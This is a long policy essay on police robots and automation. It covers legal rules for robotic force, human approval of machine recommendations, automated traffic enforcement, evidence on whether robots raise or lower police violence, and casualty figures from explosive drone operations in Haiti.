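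The Supreme Court has since moved part of the way towards Wanebo. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a fatal traffic stop, it unanimously rejected a rule that judged deadly force only by the moment of threat. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes Justice Elena Kagan's objection that such a rule puts "chronological blinders" on a court. The rejected rule came from the federal appeals court that covers Texas, so a judge there who heard a case like Dallas today would have to consider the hours of negotiation as well as the final seconds. But *Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat*, an article on the ruling's effects in Louisiana, points out that the Court did not decide whether officers' own conduct counts against them if it created the danger. Suppose police drive a robot at a frightened man, he starts firing wildly, and they then kill him to protect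 the neighbours. It isn't yet clear under American law how much the decision to send in the robot would matter.

### A suspect who attacks only the robot

*Policing Police Robots* poses a simpler case. A robot has detained a suspect, who starts shooting at it. May it shoot back?

Like Asaro, Joh thinks the answer is no if the robot is only property, but she doesn't think that classification is certain. People already argue about whether the law should punish cruelty to robots as it does cruelty to animals, partly because violence against lifelike things may encourage violence against living ones. As a compromise, she suggests that a person could authorise proportionate, non-lethal force to save the robot from destruction.

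Isaacs and colleagues take a firmer position, separating rules that restrain police from rules that give them extra power. They argue that the restraints should also apply to robots, because an arbitrary search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out, but that many of the extra powers should not, because they exist to protect officers. For example, an officer who stops someone may pat them down for weapons, but a robot can't be injured. For the same reason, they write, firing at a robot hardly justifies force against the person who fired.

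This seems right about self-defence, but it doesn't cover every attack on a robot. Bullets fired at a robot in a busy street can hit passers-by, and police could use force to protect them. Destroying police equipment is also a crime, so officers could arrest the attacker and use moderate force if he resisted. The same justifications would apply if he were shooting at a parked car. If the man with the knife behind the restaurant stabs at the robot in an empty alley, the operator can just back it away.

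### Sinclair's rules

Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, turned the case for human command into rules for American police. He expected police to adopt armed robots whatever scholars thought, and wanted limits in place first. His main principle is that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. He proposed five rules:

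1. Robots that watch or search must comply with existing law on searches, which probably limits how long they can follow someone without a warrant.
2. Robots on street patrol must work with a human partner. They may work separately only on specific jobs, such as examining a crime scene, with a person supervising on the spot.
3. High-flying drones that watch over a whole city must never use force.
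4. A robot that a person controls may use even deadly force when it patrols with a human partner, provided a person makes the decision. A fully autonomous robot may carry only weapons designed to be less lethal, such as a Taser, and must also work with a person.
5. If a fully autonomous robot wrongly kills or seriously injures someone, the police agency is liable even if nobody was careless.

Under the fourth rule, a remote operator could not claim self-defence but could still use force to protect other people from an imminent threat or to stop a dangerous suspect from escaping. Sinclair thought distance might improve these decisions because a safe operator has more time to think. But he noted that operators need detailed video and audio to judge a scene properly, and that more immersive equipment may bring back more of the stress of being there.

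These rules would probably have allowed the Dallas bombing, because officers were nearby, one of them drove the robot, and they acted to protect others. The rules are more permissive than the police departments' position in one respect, since an autonomous robot could decide to shock someone without waiting for an order. Sinclair would program the robot to favour inaction and let its human partner interrupt it, but it would not need the partner's approval before using force.

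The line between the fourth and fifth rules also leaves a gap. Suppose software wrongly detects a gun in a suspect's hand, and the operator approves a fatal shot. The special liability rule would not apply because a person made the decision, even though the software's mistake caused the death. The rule assumes that the person who gives the command has real control over what follows.

### Whether giving the command means having control

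In Dallas, people controlled the decision. Borchardt had studied the building himself and knew why the team had rejected other plans. No software advised him, he had one robot and one target, and a sergeant had time to object. Even so, his command to detonate the bomb failed twice. If Johnson had thrown down his rifle after the first attempt, police would have had a live bomb beside him without knowing why it hadn't exploded.

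Later robots could remove most of these favourable conditions. Software might identify the threat and recommend a response, leaving the operator to press "approve". A 2024 experiment suggests how that could go wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues gave more than 500 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to classify one of them without its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

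When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, about the level of chance. The participants were not trained officers, nobody's life was at stake, and the task was designed to leave them unsure. The robot would have less influence if a clear video showed a man with a rifle, but uncertain cases are the ones in which human approval is supposed to prevent mistakes.

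People don't always defer to machines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in a Wisconsin court. The judge made every bail decision but saw a computer's assessment of the defendant's risk in only some cases. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. But the computer's recommendations would have done worse if they had replaced the judge, so keeping a person in charge was useful there. However, the judge had far more time to decide than an officer facing a gunman would.

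*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review covering 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, helps to explain why results differ. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

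A rule requiring human approval should prevent more mistakes where officers judge threats better than the software does. As software improves, officers may block good recommendations and still accept some bad ones, so supporters of the rule can't assume that approval makes the decision safer. Someone might still support the rule because they want a person to answer for each use of force, even if that makes some decisions less accurate.

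The operator may also be unable to check the machine's reasoning. Joh notes that people may not know why an AI system reached its conclusion, even if they have access to the source code. This matters less when the operator can see the same evidence. If the software flags a knife, the operator can look for a knife. If it matches a face to a wanted murderer, or rates someone's movements as 90% likely to precede an attack, the operator has little evidence except the score. The operator then has to decide whether to trust the software in general, and can't do that properly during an emergency.

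Departments save little money if every robot needs its own operator, so the number of robots one person can run also matters. Roboticists estimate this number by dividing the time a robot can work after each instruction by the time it takes to give the instruction. If a robot can patrol for five minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to redirect it, one person can manage ten. This works only if the robots need attention at different times. During a mass shooting, four of the ten might need a decision on using force in the same half minute. Under a strict approval rule, three would have to wait, perhaps while someone was being shot, so the operator would be under pressure to approve all four after a glance.

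### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator can likewise protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez could have done more, since investigators found that the driver had been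 looking at a phone. But Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a machine that usually worked for hours and react within seconds when it failed.

A police operator could be in the same position after approving force on a false alert. The department could point to the approval, and the manufacturer could say that its product only gave advice. The injured person might still get nothing. Isaacs and colleagues explain that "qualified immunity" protects American officers from lawsuits unless earlier cases have clearly established the right they violated. Courts can read this requirement very narrowly. In one case, an earlier ruling against releasing a police dog on a man who was lying down did not help a man who had been sitting with his hands up. Robots will keep creating situations that no court has considered. Extending Sinclair's strict liability to force that a machine recommends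 would help victims and give departments a reason to test the advice before relying on it.

### Rules that could make human control real

The Policing Project's *Accountability*, another part of its template for legislation, would require human operators to decide where a police robot goes and how it interacts with its surroundings and with people. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself, and software could suggest a patrol area, but a person would have to take part in the choice. An audit log would automatically record the operator's commands. Only people could hold conversations through the robot, and they would have to identify themselves and their agency at the start. State officials, such as an attorney general or inspector general, would carry out regular audits.

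The Policing Project's rule addresses a weakness in having a person approve force only at the last step. By the time an operator decides whether to shock someone, the robot may already have followed him, cornered him and frightened him into reaching for something. Under the rule, a person would also have made those earlier choices. The same template contains the moratorium on force, so the rule does not authorize armed robots.

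But the rule requires only a "reasonable degree of control" and leaves lawmakers and courts to define it. An audit log could show that an officer approved a command at 10:42 p.m. but not whether the officer understood it. A more useful log would also record what was on the screen, what the software recommended, how long the officer took and how many other robots the officer was watching. Auditors could then see whether an officer had approved 200 recommendations in a row, spending two seconds on each.

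Isaacs and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for any city that allows robots to use force, though they think there is a strong case for never arming them. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it met the rules. Officers would have strong duties to calm the situation first, and independent reviewers would examine every use of force in public. Lawmakers might also allow robot force only where it replaced lethal force with something milder, which would have ruled out the Dallas bomb.

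A second person helps only if that person judges independently. A supervisor who sees the same alert and score as the operator may make the same mistake. Having people form their own opinion before they see the machine's recommendation isn't enough either, since Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds. Departments could test their staff by including false recommendations in training exercises and counting how many they approve. An operator who catches very few of them provides little control, even if the policy requires a human decision.

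## The case for leaving more of the decision to the machine

An officer who approves a robot's advice after a two-second glance adds little to the decision. One response is to give the officer more time and better information. Another is to let the machine decide more on its own, provided people have written and tested its rules beforehand.

### What a machine can do that an officer can't

One argument for delegation is that a robot can be held to a stricter standard than an officer when it uses force. An officer facing a man with a knife may be frightened, tired or angry, and American law allows for this by asking what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done. A robot can't be killed, so its designers might forbid it to use a shock device unless the man moved towards another person, and make it back away otherwise. No department could demand that of an officer within reach of the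 knife. *Policing Police Robots* raised the hope that using robots to help with arrests and searches would reduce injuries to suspects as well as officers.

A department can also test a machine before deploying it. It could run the software through 10,000 simulated calls about a person with a knife, count how often it shocked someone holding a phone, correct the software and repeat the test. Officers train in simulators too, but they don't all learn the same lesson, whereas every machine can run the same corrected software.

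People disagree about how much such tests would prove. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, describe automated systems as completely predictable, because the same input always produces the same response. Isaacs and colleagues call robots unpredictable by design, because code from several developers interacts and engineers often train a system to reach a goal instead of writing out each step. Both descriptions could be true of one robot, which might always respond the same way to the same video but never record exactly the same video twice, even in the same alley. A department would therefore have to keep counting errors after the tests ended.

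The last advantage is uniformity. Isaacs and colleagues note that American officers stop, search and arrest Black people disproportionately, partly because of biases they may not know they have. A robot could take the choice away from the officer by stopping every driver who committed a given offence, or none of them. Bias could still enter if police sent most of the robots to Black neighbourhoods. It could also enter if a robot chose its own patrol area by using old tickets to predict where drivers break the law, because it would return to wherever officers had written the most tickets.

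### MacIntosh on the rule of law

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that a society committed to the rule of law should automate its enforcement as far as possible. His *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) is mainly about war but applies the argument to police and courts. The rule of law means that everyone lives under the same principles, impartially applied. Human officials are partial, get tired, and can't work out everything their principles imply. Societies have accepted this because only humans could do the job. If machines could apply the rules without these failings, using them would bring society closer to the rule of law.

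MacIntosh adds that legal systems already divide the work. Legislators make the law, judges interpret it and police arrest people who appear to have broken it. An officer can complain about a law but can't rewrite it. A police robot would therefore only have to do an officer's job at least as well as the fallible people who do it now, and wouldn't need enough wisdom to run the whole justice system.

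Fallible people write the software, but MacIntosh argues that they write it at leisure, away from any danger, while colleagues, judges and interest groups check it for bias. A reviewer can find and correct a bad rule before it hurts anyone, which isn't possible with an officer's reflexes. This advantage depends on outsiders being able to inspect the software. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* reports that courts across the United States found serious flaws in the breath-testing devices used on drivers and in the devices' software, yet defendants still struggle to get the source code because manufacturers and courts often refuse to release it.

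MacIntosh also recognises that his argument may assume too simple a picture of law. He distinguishes a "rote" view, on which law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally, from a "deliberation" view, on which the rules are inherently ambiguous and people argue about what they mean in each case. Parking rules and income tax could be automated on either view. But "disorderly conduct", like most of what an officer has to judge in a street encounter, fits the deliberation view much better.

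He also noticed that perception can be harder to automate than reasoning. In 2016 it was easier to build software that diagnosed an illness from a list of symptoms than software that could see that a patient was in pain. So his argument is strongest for offences that a sensor can measure, and weaker for the man with the knife behind the restaurant, where the right decision depends on noticing that he is a cook on his break.

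If software became better than officers at judging threats, the case for delegation would be hard to reject, because officers' corrections would then tend to make decisions worse. But MacIntosh's argument applies only to machines that do the job at least as well as a person, and he offers no evidence that any machine does so in street policing.

### Which police work would go first

Policing may be easier to automate than people expect when they think of it as catching criminals. Joh (2019) points out in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* that most police work is patrol, and that most patrol is uneventful. Officers direct traffic, attend accidents, settle arguments and drive around. They seldom make arrests and rarely fire their guns.

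Traffic enforcement would be among the easiest tasks to hand over, because roadside sensors could detect speeding or a faulty vehicle and issue the ticket. Software could also write reports from body-camera recordings, saving officers the hours of paperwork that can follow an arrest. Someone has patented a self-driving police car that would pick up an arrested person, scan them for weapons, test them for alcohol, read them their rights, and arrange a lawyer and bail.

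Police often stop a car for a minor offence when they really want to look for drugs or guns. If traffic tickets were automated and sent by post, police would lose that opportunity. Officers may see this as a serious drawback, but for a driver whom police keep stopping over a brake light, it might be the best argument for automation.

Joh's main worry is deskilling, where people lose skills they no longer practise because a machine does the work. A metalworker who switches to operating a filing machine, for example, gradually forgets how to file parts by hand. The police skill most at risk is recognising suspicious behaviour. Departments already use software to forecast where crime will happen, and Chicago's police used a program to list the people most at risk of gun violence. An officer who spends years responding to alerts gets little practice at noticing trouble without them.

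American courts have based a good deal of law on that skill. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a stop and pat-down by Martin McFadden, a Cleveland officer who had watched three men outside a store. The Court stressed his 30 years of experience with thieves in the neighbourhood. Judges have deferred to officers' trained judgment ever since. If software picks out the suspect, that reason for deference disappears. Joh suggests that judges might even have to state as a number how much suspicion the law requires, which the Supreme Court has refused to do.

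Deskilling also makes it harder to combine delegation with human control. Officers learn what normal looks like from routine cases, so a department that left those cases to software would make its officers less prepared to step in when the software goes wrong. To keep them prepared, the department would have to reserve some routine cases for people or pay for a lot of simulator training, and either would use up part of the savings.

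### Where the discretion goes

The main objection to delegation is that programming a machine only moves discretion from the officer to whoever writes the program.

The theory behind this objection began with the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers, in effect make policy. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that don't settle every question, so they develop habits for deciding whom to help, punish or ignore. For example, if most officers ignore drivers who are less than 10 miles an hour over the posted speed limit, the limit in practice is about 10 miles an hour higher.

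In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, described how computers had changed officials' power to decide cases at the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once judged each file themselves. Later they entered the facts on a screen, and the software left them less to decide. Eventually the system processed nearly all cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a "system-level bureaucracy". Its influential members were the lawyers, managers and software designers who turned the statute into code, and most of them had no contact with the students and drivers whose cases it decided.

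A police robot would extend this from offices to the street. Suppose its designers tell it to sound a warning whenever it sees a blade longer than four inches. They may have chosen four inches because the camera couldn't reliably detect anything shorter. An officer who mistakes a cook's kitchen knife for a threat frightens one person, but the same mistake by a designer would be repeated in every city that buys the robot.

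However, moving discretion from officers to the people who write the rules can also improve how it is used. A city could publish the four-inch rule, debate it and replace it overnight, whereas nobody publishes officers' private habits and a police chief can't change them all at once. The objection is therefore a reason to make sure that the people who write the rules know they are making policy and have the authority to make it, not a reason to leave the decision with officers.

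### One speed limit, 52 programs

A 2013 experiment suggests that programmers can make policy without meaning to. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues report that they chose a law that seems to leave nothing to interpretation, the speed limit, and asked 52 programmers to automate its enforcement. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and worked separately.

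All of them received the same data, which consisted of the speeds a Toyota Prius had recorded during a real commute of about an hour and the speed limits along the route. Each program had to find the violations and issue mock tickets. The groups' instructions ranged from implementing the letter of the law to following a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked and which someone also explained to the group aloud.

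*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on the one-hour trip. Police had at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none.

The programmers differed over questions that the law didn't answer, such as whether to tolerate a small excess and when one offence ended and the next began. They had no reason to disagree about the car's speed. Suppose a car travels at 67 miles an hour in a 65 zone for ten minutes, and the sensor takes a reading every second. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats an unbroken run of readings as one offence issues one ticket, or two if the driver briefly slows to 65 halfway. A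 program that tolerates an excess of 5 miles an hour issues none. In the real drive, the Prius also went over the limit on hills, even with its cruise control set to the limit.

Careful drafting and review of the specification made the programs more alike, which partly supports MacIntosh, but some differences remained. The people who drafted the specification also had to settle the same open questions, so they took over the discretion that the other programmers had used. A real city would run only one program and treat all its drivers the same way. The spread of results shows how much power whoever wrote that program would have.

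The students had no legal training and knew that the tickets were fake. Any real agency would also notice a driver with 500 tickets. Still, Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the students said no, though one was willing if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

Adding lawyers may not solve the problem. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy statute into a tool that would tell people how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it was. The participants didn't notice the errors.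 They were students working quickly on a partly vague law, so a well-funded police supplier might do better. But its staff could also be confident and wrong, and a robot would then act on their mistakes.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by writing laws with software in mind. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) explain that laws meant for automated enforcement run into trouble when they are written in ordinary language, because the gaps and ambiguities allow several interpretations. In the meantime, local agencies tend to fill the gaps. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, surveyed American speed-camera programmes and found striking differences in how agencies ran them. The survey also found that 63% of respondents didn't know about the speed-camera guidelines NHTSA had helped publish in 2008, although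 their programmes followed them on many points.

### Enforcing every minor offence

Even a perfectly accurate program could do harm if it punished every offence it detected. Legislators usually set penalties assuming that police will catch only a few offenders. If police catch one speeding trip in 500 and the fine is $200, speeding costs a driver an average of 40 cents a trip. If a machine catches every speeding trip, the average rises to $200, making the punishment 500 times harsher without a vote to change it.

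Drivers would slow down. *Data Enforced* (2021), a study of speed cameras in Washington, D.C., found that the share of passing vehicles that received a citation at 29 sites fell from 1.18% in the first month to 0.79% after a year. At three of the cameras that issued the most citations, it fell as low as 0.5% after three years. This fits the idea that reliable enforcement changes behaviour, though some drivers may have learned to slow down only near the cameras. The decline also makes 500 tickets an hour a poor long-term forecast.

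Slower traffic saves lives, so speeding is one of the better candidates for full enforcement. But automated prosecution of traffic violations is still very rare in the United States, according to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026).

For other offences the benefits are smaller. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that people may want perfect enforcement against commercial vehicles that block bus lanes, but not against jaywalkers. Someone who can't pay a fine may lose their driving licence, and then their job. People who fear punishment for trivial things may also stop trusting the police or reporting serious crimes.

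Hartzog and colleagues add that some offences are justified, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen branch. An officer can see the branch, but a program can take account of it only if its designers anticipated it. They also argue that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, including the kind that helped Martin Luther King and Gandhi to change unjust laws. This argument is stronger against robots that could identify everyone at a banned march than against traffic cameras.

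Their remedy is to keep enforcement inefficient on purpose. They divide it into surveillance, analysis and action, and say that a government that automates one of these should keep or add human effort in another. For example, if cameras find the offences, a person should review them, and if software also decides who is guilty, a person should hear the appeals. This work would slow the system down, so police would have to concentrate on the offences that mattered.

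But scarce human attention also allowed officers to punish some people and overlook others. If a robot flags 1,000 jaywalkers and an officer has time to fine 20, someone has to choose the 20, and the old disparities can return. Choosing them by lottery would be fairer. Simpler still, legislators could cut the fine, write a tolerance into the law or repeal the offence. Deliberate inefficiency makes most sense as a safeguard in the years before they act.

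### A street stop, in three questions

Leaving decisions to a machine raises harder problems when it deals with people face to face. Isaacs and colleagues propose three questions for deciding whether the rules for officers should also apply to robots. For example, a patrol robot might see a man hurrying away from a shop whose alarm is ringing and order him to wait.

Officers' power to stop people doesn't settle whether robots should do it. Isaacs and colleagues are sceptical, because the legitimacy of the police depends on trust, which a robot's appearance, manner of speaking and degree of automation could all undermine. They might allow no robotic stops, or only stops that an officer supervises. Also, if the man keeps walking, a robot that can't use force can only follow him and call an officer, who then makes the real stop. Anyone who wants robots to stop people on their own will therefore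 soon have to decide whether robots may hold them.

Pat-downs protect officers from hidden weapons, so a robot has little claim to that power. It seems to have no better claim to the deference that courts give to an officer's experience. McFadden, the detective in Terry v. Ohio, could describe 30 years of watching thieves, but a robot can supply only a score. A court should therefore ask how often the people it flagged turned out to have done anything wrong. If one in 50 had, the robot's alert is a poor reason to detain anyone.

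Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and they can't hold the person for longer than is reasonable. Isaacs and colleagues would apply both rules to robots because the harm behind them, arbitrary or drawn-out detention, would remain. The time limit might even have to be stricter, since an officer has other calls to answer and a robot could hold someone all night.

The same questions have more mixed answers when police search a home. Isaacs and colleagues might allow a robot in only for a particular reason, such as a suspicion that someone has set traps. After an arrest in a home, officers may look quickly through it for anyone who could attack them. A robot needs less protection, but the check can also protect other people in the house, so the rule might allow the check only when police have reason to think someone else is there. The duty to tell arrested people their rights would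 not change, because a machine can pressure someone into talking at least as easily as an officer can.

The third question covers only harms that the old rules already address. When an officer stops the man outside the shop and lets him go, little may remain except a short report. A robot could keep his face, his voice and a record of where he went next. Isaacs and colleagues accept that, for this reason, extending the existing rules would not be enough. The extended rules would limit how long the robot could hold the man but not how long the police could keep the recording.

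## Whether robots make police force rarer or more common

Police robots, armed or not, let officers stay far away from suspects. Optimists expect officers to hurt fewer people as a result, while pessimists expect them to hurt more.

### Two effects of distance

Optimists expect officers who aren't in danger to use less force, because they are calmer and can wait for a negotiator. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a Taser has a short range, so an officer facing an armed person often can't get close enough to use one. A robot could carry the Taser within range, and police might then avoid using a gun.

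Pessimists expect force to become more common because robots reduce the risk to officers and a suspect on a screen may seem less human. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to "a video game". Remote control also lets several people share a decision, so each may feel less responsible, although a group in a quiet room might also be calmer than one officer at the scene.

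In *Bad Cop, No Robot*, Kristian (2020) expects police to start using robots for routine work, as they did with SWAT teams. American police created these heavily armed units for hostage-takings, barricades and riots. Such emergencies now account for fewer than one in ten SWAT raids, and most raids are for drugs and other consensual crimes. This precedent shows that police can turn an emergency tool into an everyday one. It doesn't show whether keeping officers at a safe distance makes force more common, because SWAT raids multiplied even though they put officers in danger.

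### What someone would have to count

Robots could make a police department less likely to use force in each encounter but still increase how often it uses force overall. Suppose police deal with 1,000 armed people a year and use force against 20 of them. With robots, they use force against only 12 in every 1,000. But robots make it safer to respond, so police now take on 2,000 such encounters a year and use force in 24. Force per encounter has fallen by 40%, but the total has risen by 20%.

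A useful study would record how many encounters police had, how often they used force and how badly they hurt people. It would also need to compare calls of similar danger with and without robots. Departments tend to send robots to the most dangerous calls, so those calls could end in more violence than others even if the robots reduced the violence.

### Taking a gun away

In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded man, whom Isaacs and colleagues describe as a hostage-taker. Optimists hope for outcomes like this, because the deputies had much less reason to shoot the man once his gun was gone. Nobody can know whether they would have shot him without the robot. Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman the same year, and two cases can't show which outcome is more typical.

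### A simulated school shooting

A robot might also reduce violence by getting in an attacker's way. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested this with 150 men, mostly in their twenties, who played a school shooter. Each wore a headset and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as he could in a virtual replica of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a massacre.

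In most versions, two robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. Some followed five metres behind the shooter, while others raced to where software predicted he would be five seconds later. The robots also differed in how they distracted him. About 30 men took part in each version.

| What the robots did | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Raced to the shooter | 32.1 |
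| Raced to him with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
| Followed him with lights, a siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Raced to him with lights, a siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most aggressive robots cut the number of victims by 47%. Most of that reduction seems to have come from smoke. Adding smoke to the lights and siren cut the number by 36%, whereas adding lights and a siren to a bare robot made a difference small enough to be due to chance. The robots taken together reduced the number of victims by about a quarter, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance once McClurg corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.057).

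Real robots may be less effective than the simulated ones, which always knew where the shooter was and had sensors and motors that never failed. Real smoke might also slow down people trying to escape. McClurg describes the group without robots both as part of this study and as coming from an earlier one. If it came from an earlier one, participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways.

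The experiment counted the shooter's victims and did not measure police use of force. It bears on police use of force only indirectly, because a shooter slowed by smoke might still be alive and cornered when officers arrive, or officers might have to search for him in the smoke.

### Drones that arrive before the officers

Chula Vista, the Californian city that sends drones to emergency calls, reports that drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, while officers on the ground took 6.3. For less urgent calls, the averages were 6.2 and 10.5 minutes. In nearly a quarter of cases, the drone's operator could close the call without sending an officer.

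Officers can't use force if they never arrive, so those cases support the optimists' view. However, the cases were probably mild, such as a report of a suspicious person who had already left, and few would have ended in violence. In one case, though, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way.

None of these figures measure how often officers used force or injured anyone. The city could find out from its own records. Drones can't fly in bad weather, so it could compare the number of injuries on similar calls on days when the drones flew and days when they didn't.

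Patrol robots raise the same measurement problem. Knightscope credited its K5 robot with a 46% fall in crime reports, a 68% fall in citations and a 27% rise in arrests in Huntington Park, California. If the robot did cause more arrests, it also created more occasions for police to use force. But the city's police chief admitted there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot, so it probably had little to do with any of these changes.

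### Whether people obey a robot

How much force police use also depends on how people react to the robot. If someone ignores a robot's order to stop, police have to give up or send an officer, who may meet a person who is already angry. Kristian notes that a robot could make people more or less afraid, and so change how likely they are to fight or run.

Laboratory findings on whether people obey robots are mixed. In one experiment in McClurg's review, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more human-like, but several other studies found that a human-like appearance made no significant difference. People doing a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. In another study, people were less likely to comply when a robot handed out punishments. That result matters most for policing because police orders usually carry a threat of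 punishment.

*Trusting Robocop* used a situation closer to police work. Participants watched a video of a security robot checking badges at an entrance. The robot let two men through and refused a third. He looked confused and kept approaching, and the robot gave him a final warning. Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted the robot. Their answers can't show whether they would have backed away themselves.

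People have also attacked robots outside the laboratory. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) lists a man who beat a security robot to the ground in Silicon Valley, another who hit a robot in Moscow with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help, and a group in San Francisco who covered one in barbecue sauce. In Huntington Park, the police chief said the K5 had been useful for investigating people who tipped it over or vandalised it. These cases don't show how common attacks are, because nobody reports the encounters in which people leave a robot alone.

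### The toy-gun problem

A robot could also increase the use of force by mistaking something harmless for a threat. Colledanchise imagines a man and a woman in an abandoned building playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. A bystander reports them as trespassers, and police send in a drone. The drone sees the woman shooting at the man with a rifle and disables her with a Taser.

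In this example the drone's software correctly detects a woman firing what looks like a rifle at someone, but misinterprets what that means. Software that recognised every object perfectly could still make this mistake. Recognition can also fail. Colledanchise fooled a commercial image-recognition service into labelling a printout of a fire extinguisher as a real one with 94% confidence. Newer software may be harder to fool in this way, but it would still have to work out that two people with realistic guns were playing.

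Human officers also mistake harmless people for threats. Colledanchise cites three Swedish officers who fatally shot a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and another officer who fired at an autistic man, wrongly believing that the man was holding his therapist hostage.

How often a machine's gun alerts are wrong depends heavily on where police use it. Suppose software detects 99% of real guns and wrongly reports a gun for 2% of people who don't have one. On patrol it scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are holding guns. It will flag about ten armed people and 200 unarmed ones, so about 95% of its alerts will be wrong. If police use it only on calls about a gunman, and half of the people they find are armed, only about 2% of its alerts will be wrong. A department that tested the software on emergency calls and then used it on patrol would find a much larger share of its alerts wrong than in the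 test.

Distance helps here if the robot or its operator uses the extra time, as the operator in Chula Vista did with the lighter. A robot that fired as soon as its software detected a gun would lose that advantage.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

Police outside the United States have fitted robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. But by far the most evidence on armed police drones comes from Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In March 2025, a task force created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began attacking the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. The task force works with Haitian police and a private military company, Vectus Global. According to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), the pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes.

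Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations between March 1, 2025 and January 21, 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. The operations killed an average of 8.8 people each, and the deadliest killed 57. On September 20, 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was about to give presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people outside the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports only four child deaths in what appears to be the same attack, so such counts are uncertain.

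The United Nations office in Haiti (BINUH) counts deaths in ground operations separately. Subtracting these from all deaths in operations against gangs gives the number of people killed from the air. The table combines BINUH's figures for the last quarter of 2025 with those for the first quarter of 2026 from its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026).

| Operations | People killed | Of these, not linked to gangs |
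|---|---|---|
| Ground, October to December 2025 | 498 | 55 (11%) |
| Drones and helicopters, October to December 2025 | 419 | 19 (5%) |
| Ground, January to March 2026 | 626 | 155 (25%) |
| Drones, January to March 2026 | 523 | 41 (8%) |

Deaths from the air and deaths on the ground both rose by about a quarter. If drones had been replacing more dangerous ground operations, deaths on the ground should have fallen. The drones therefore seem to have added to the killing, though more intense fighting could have driven up both numbers.

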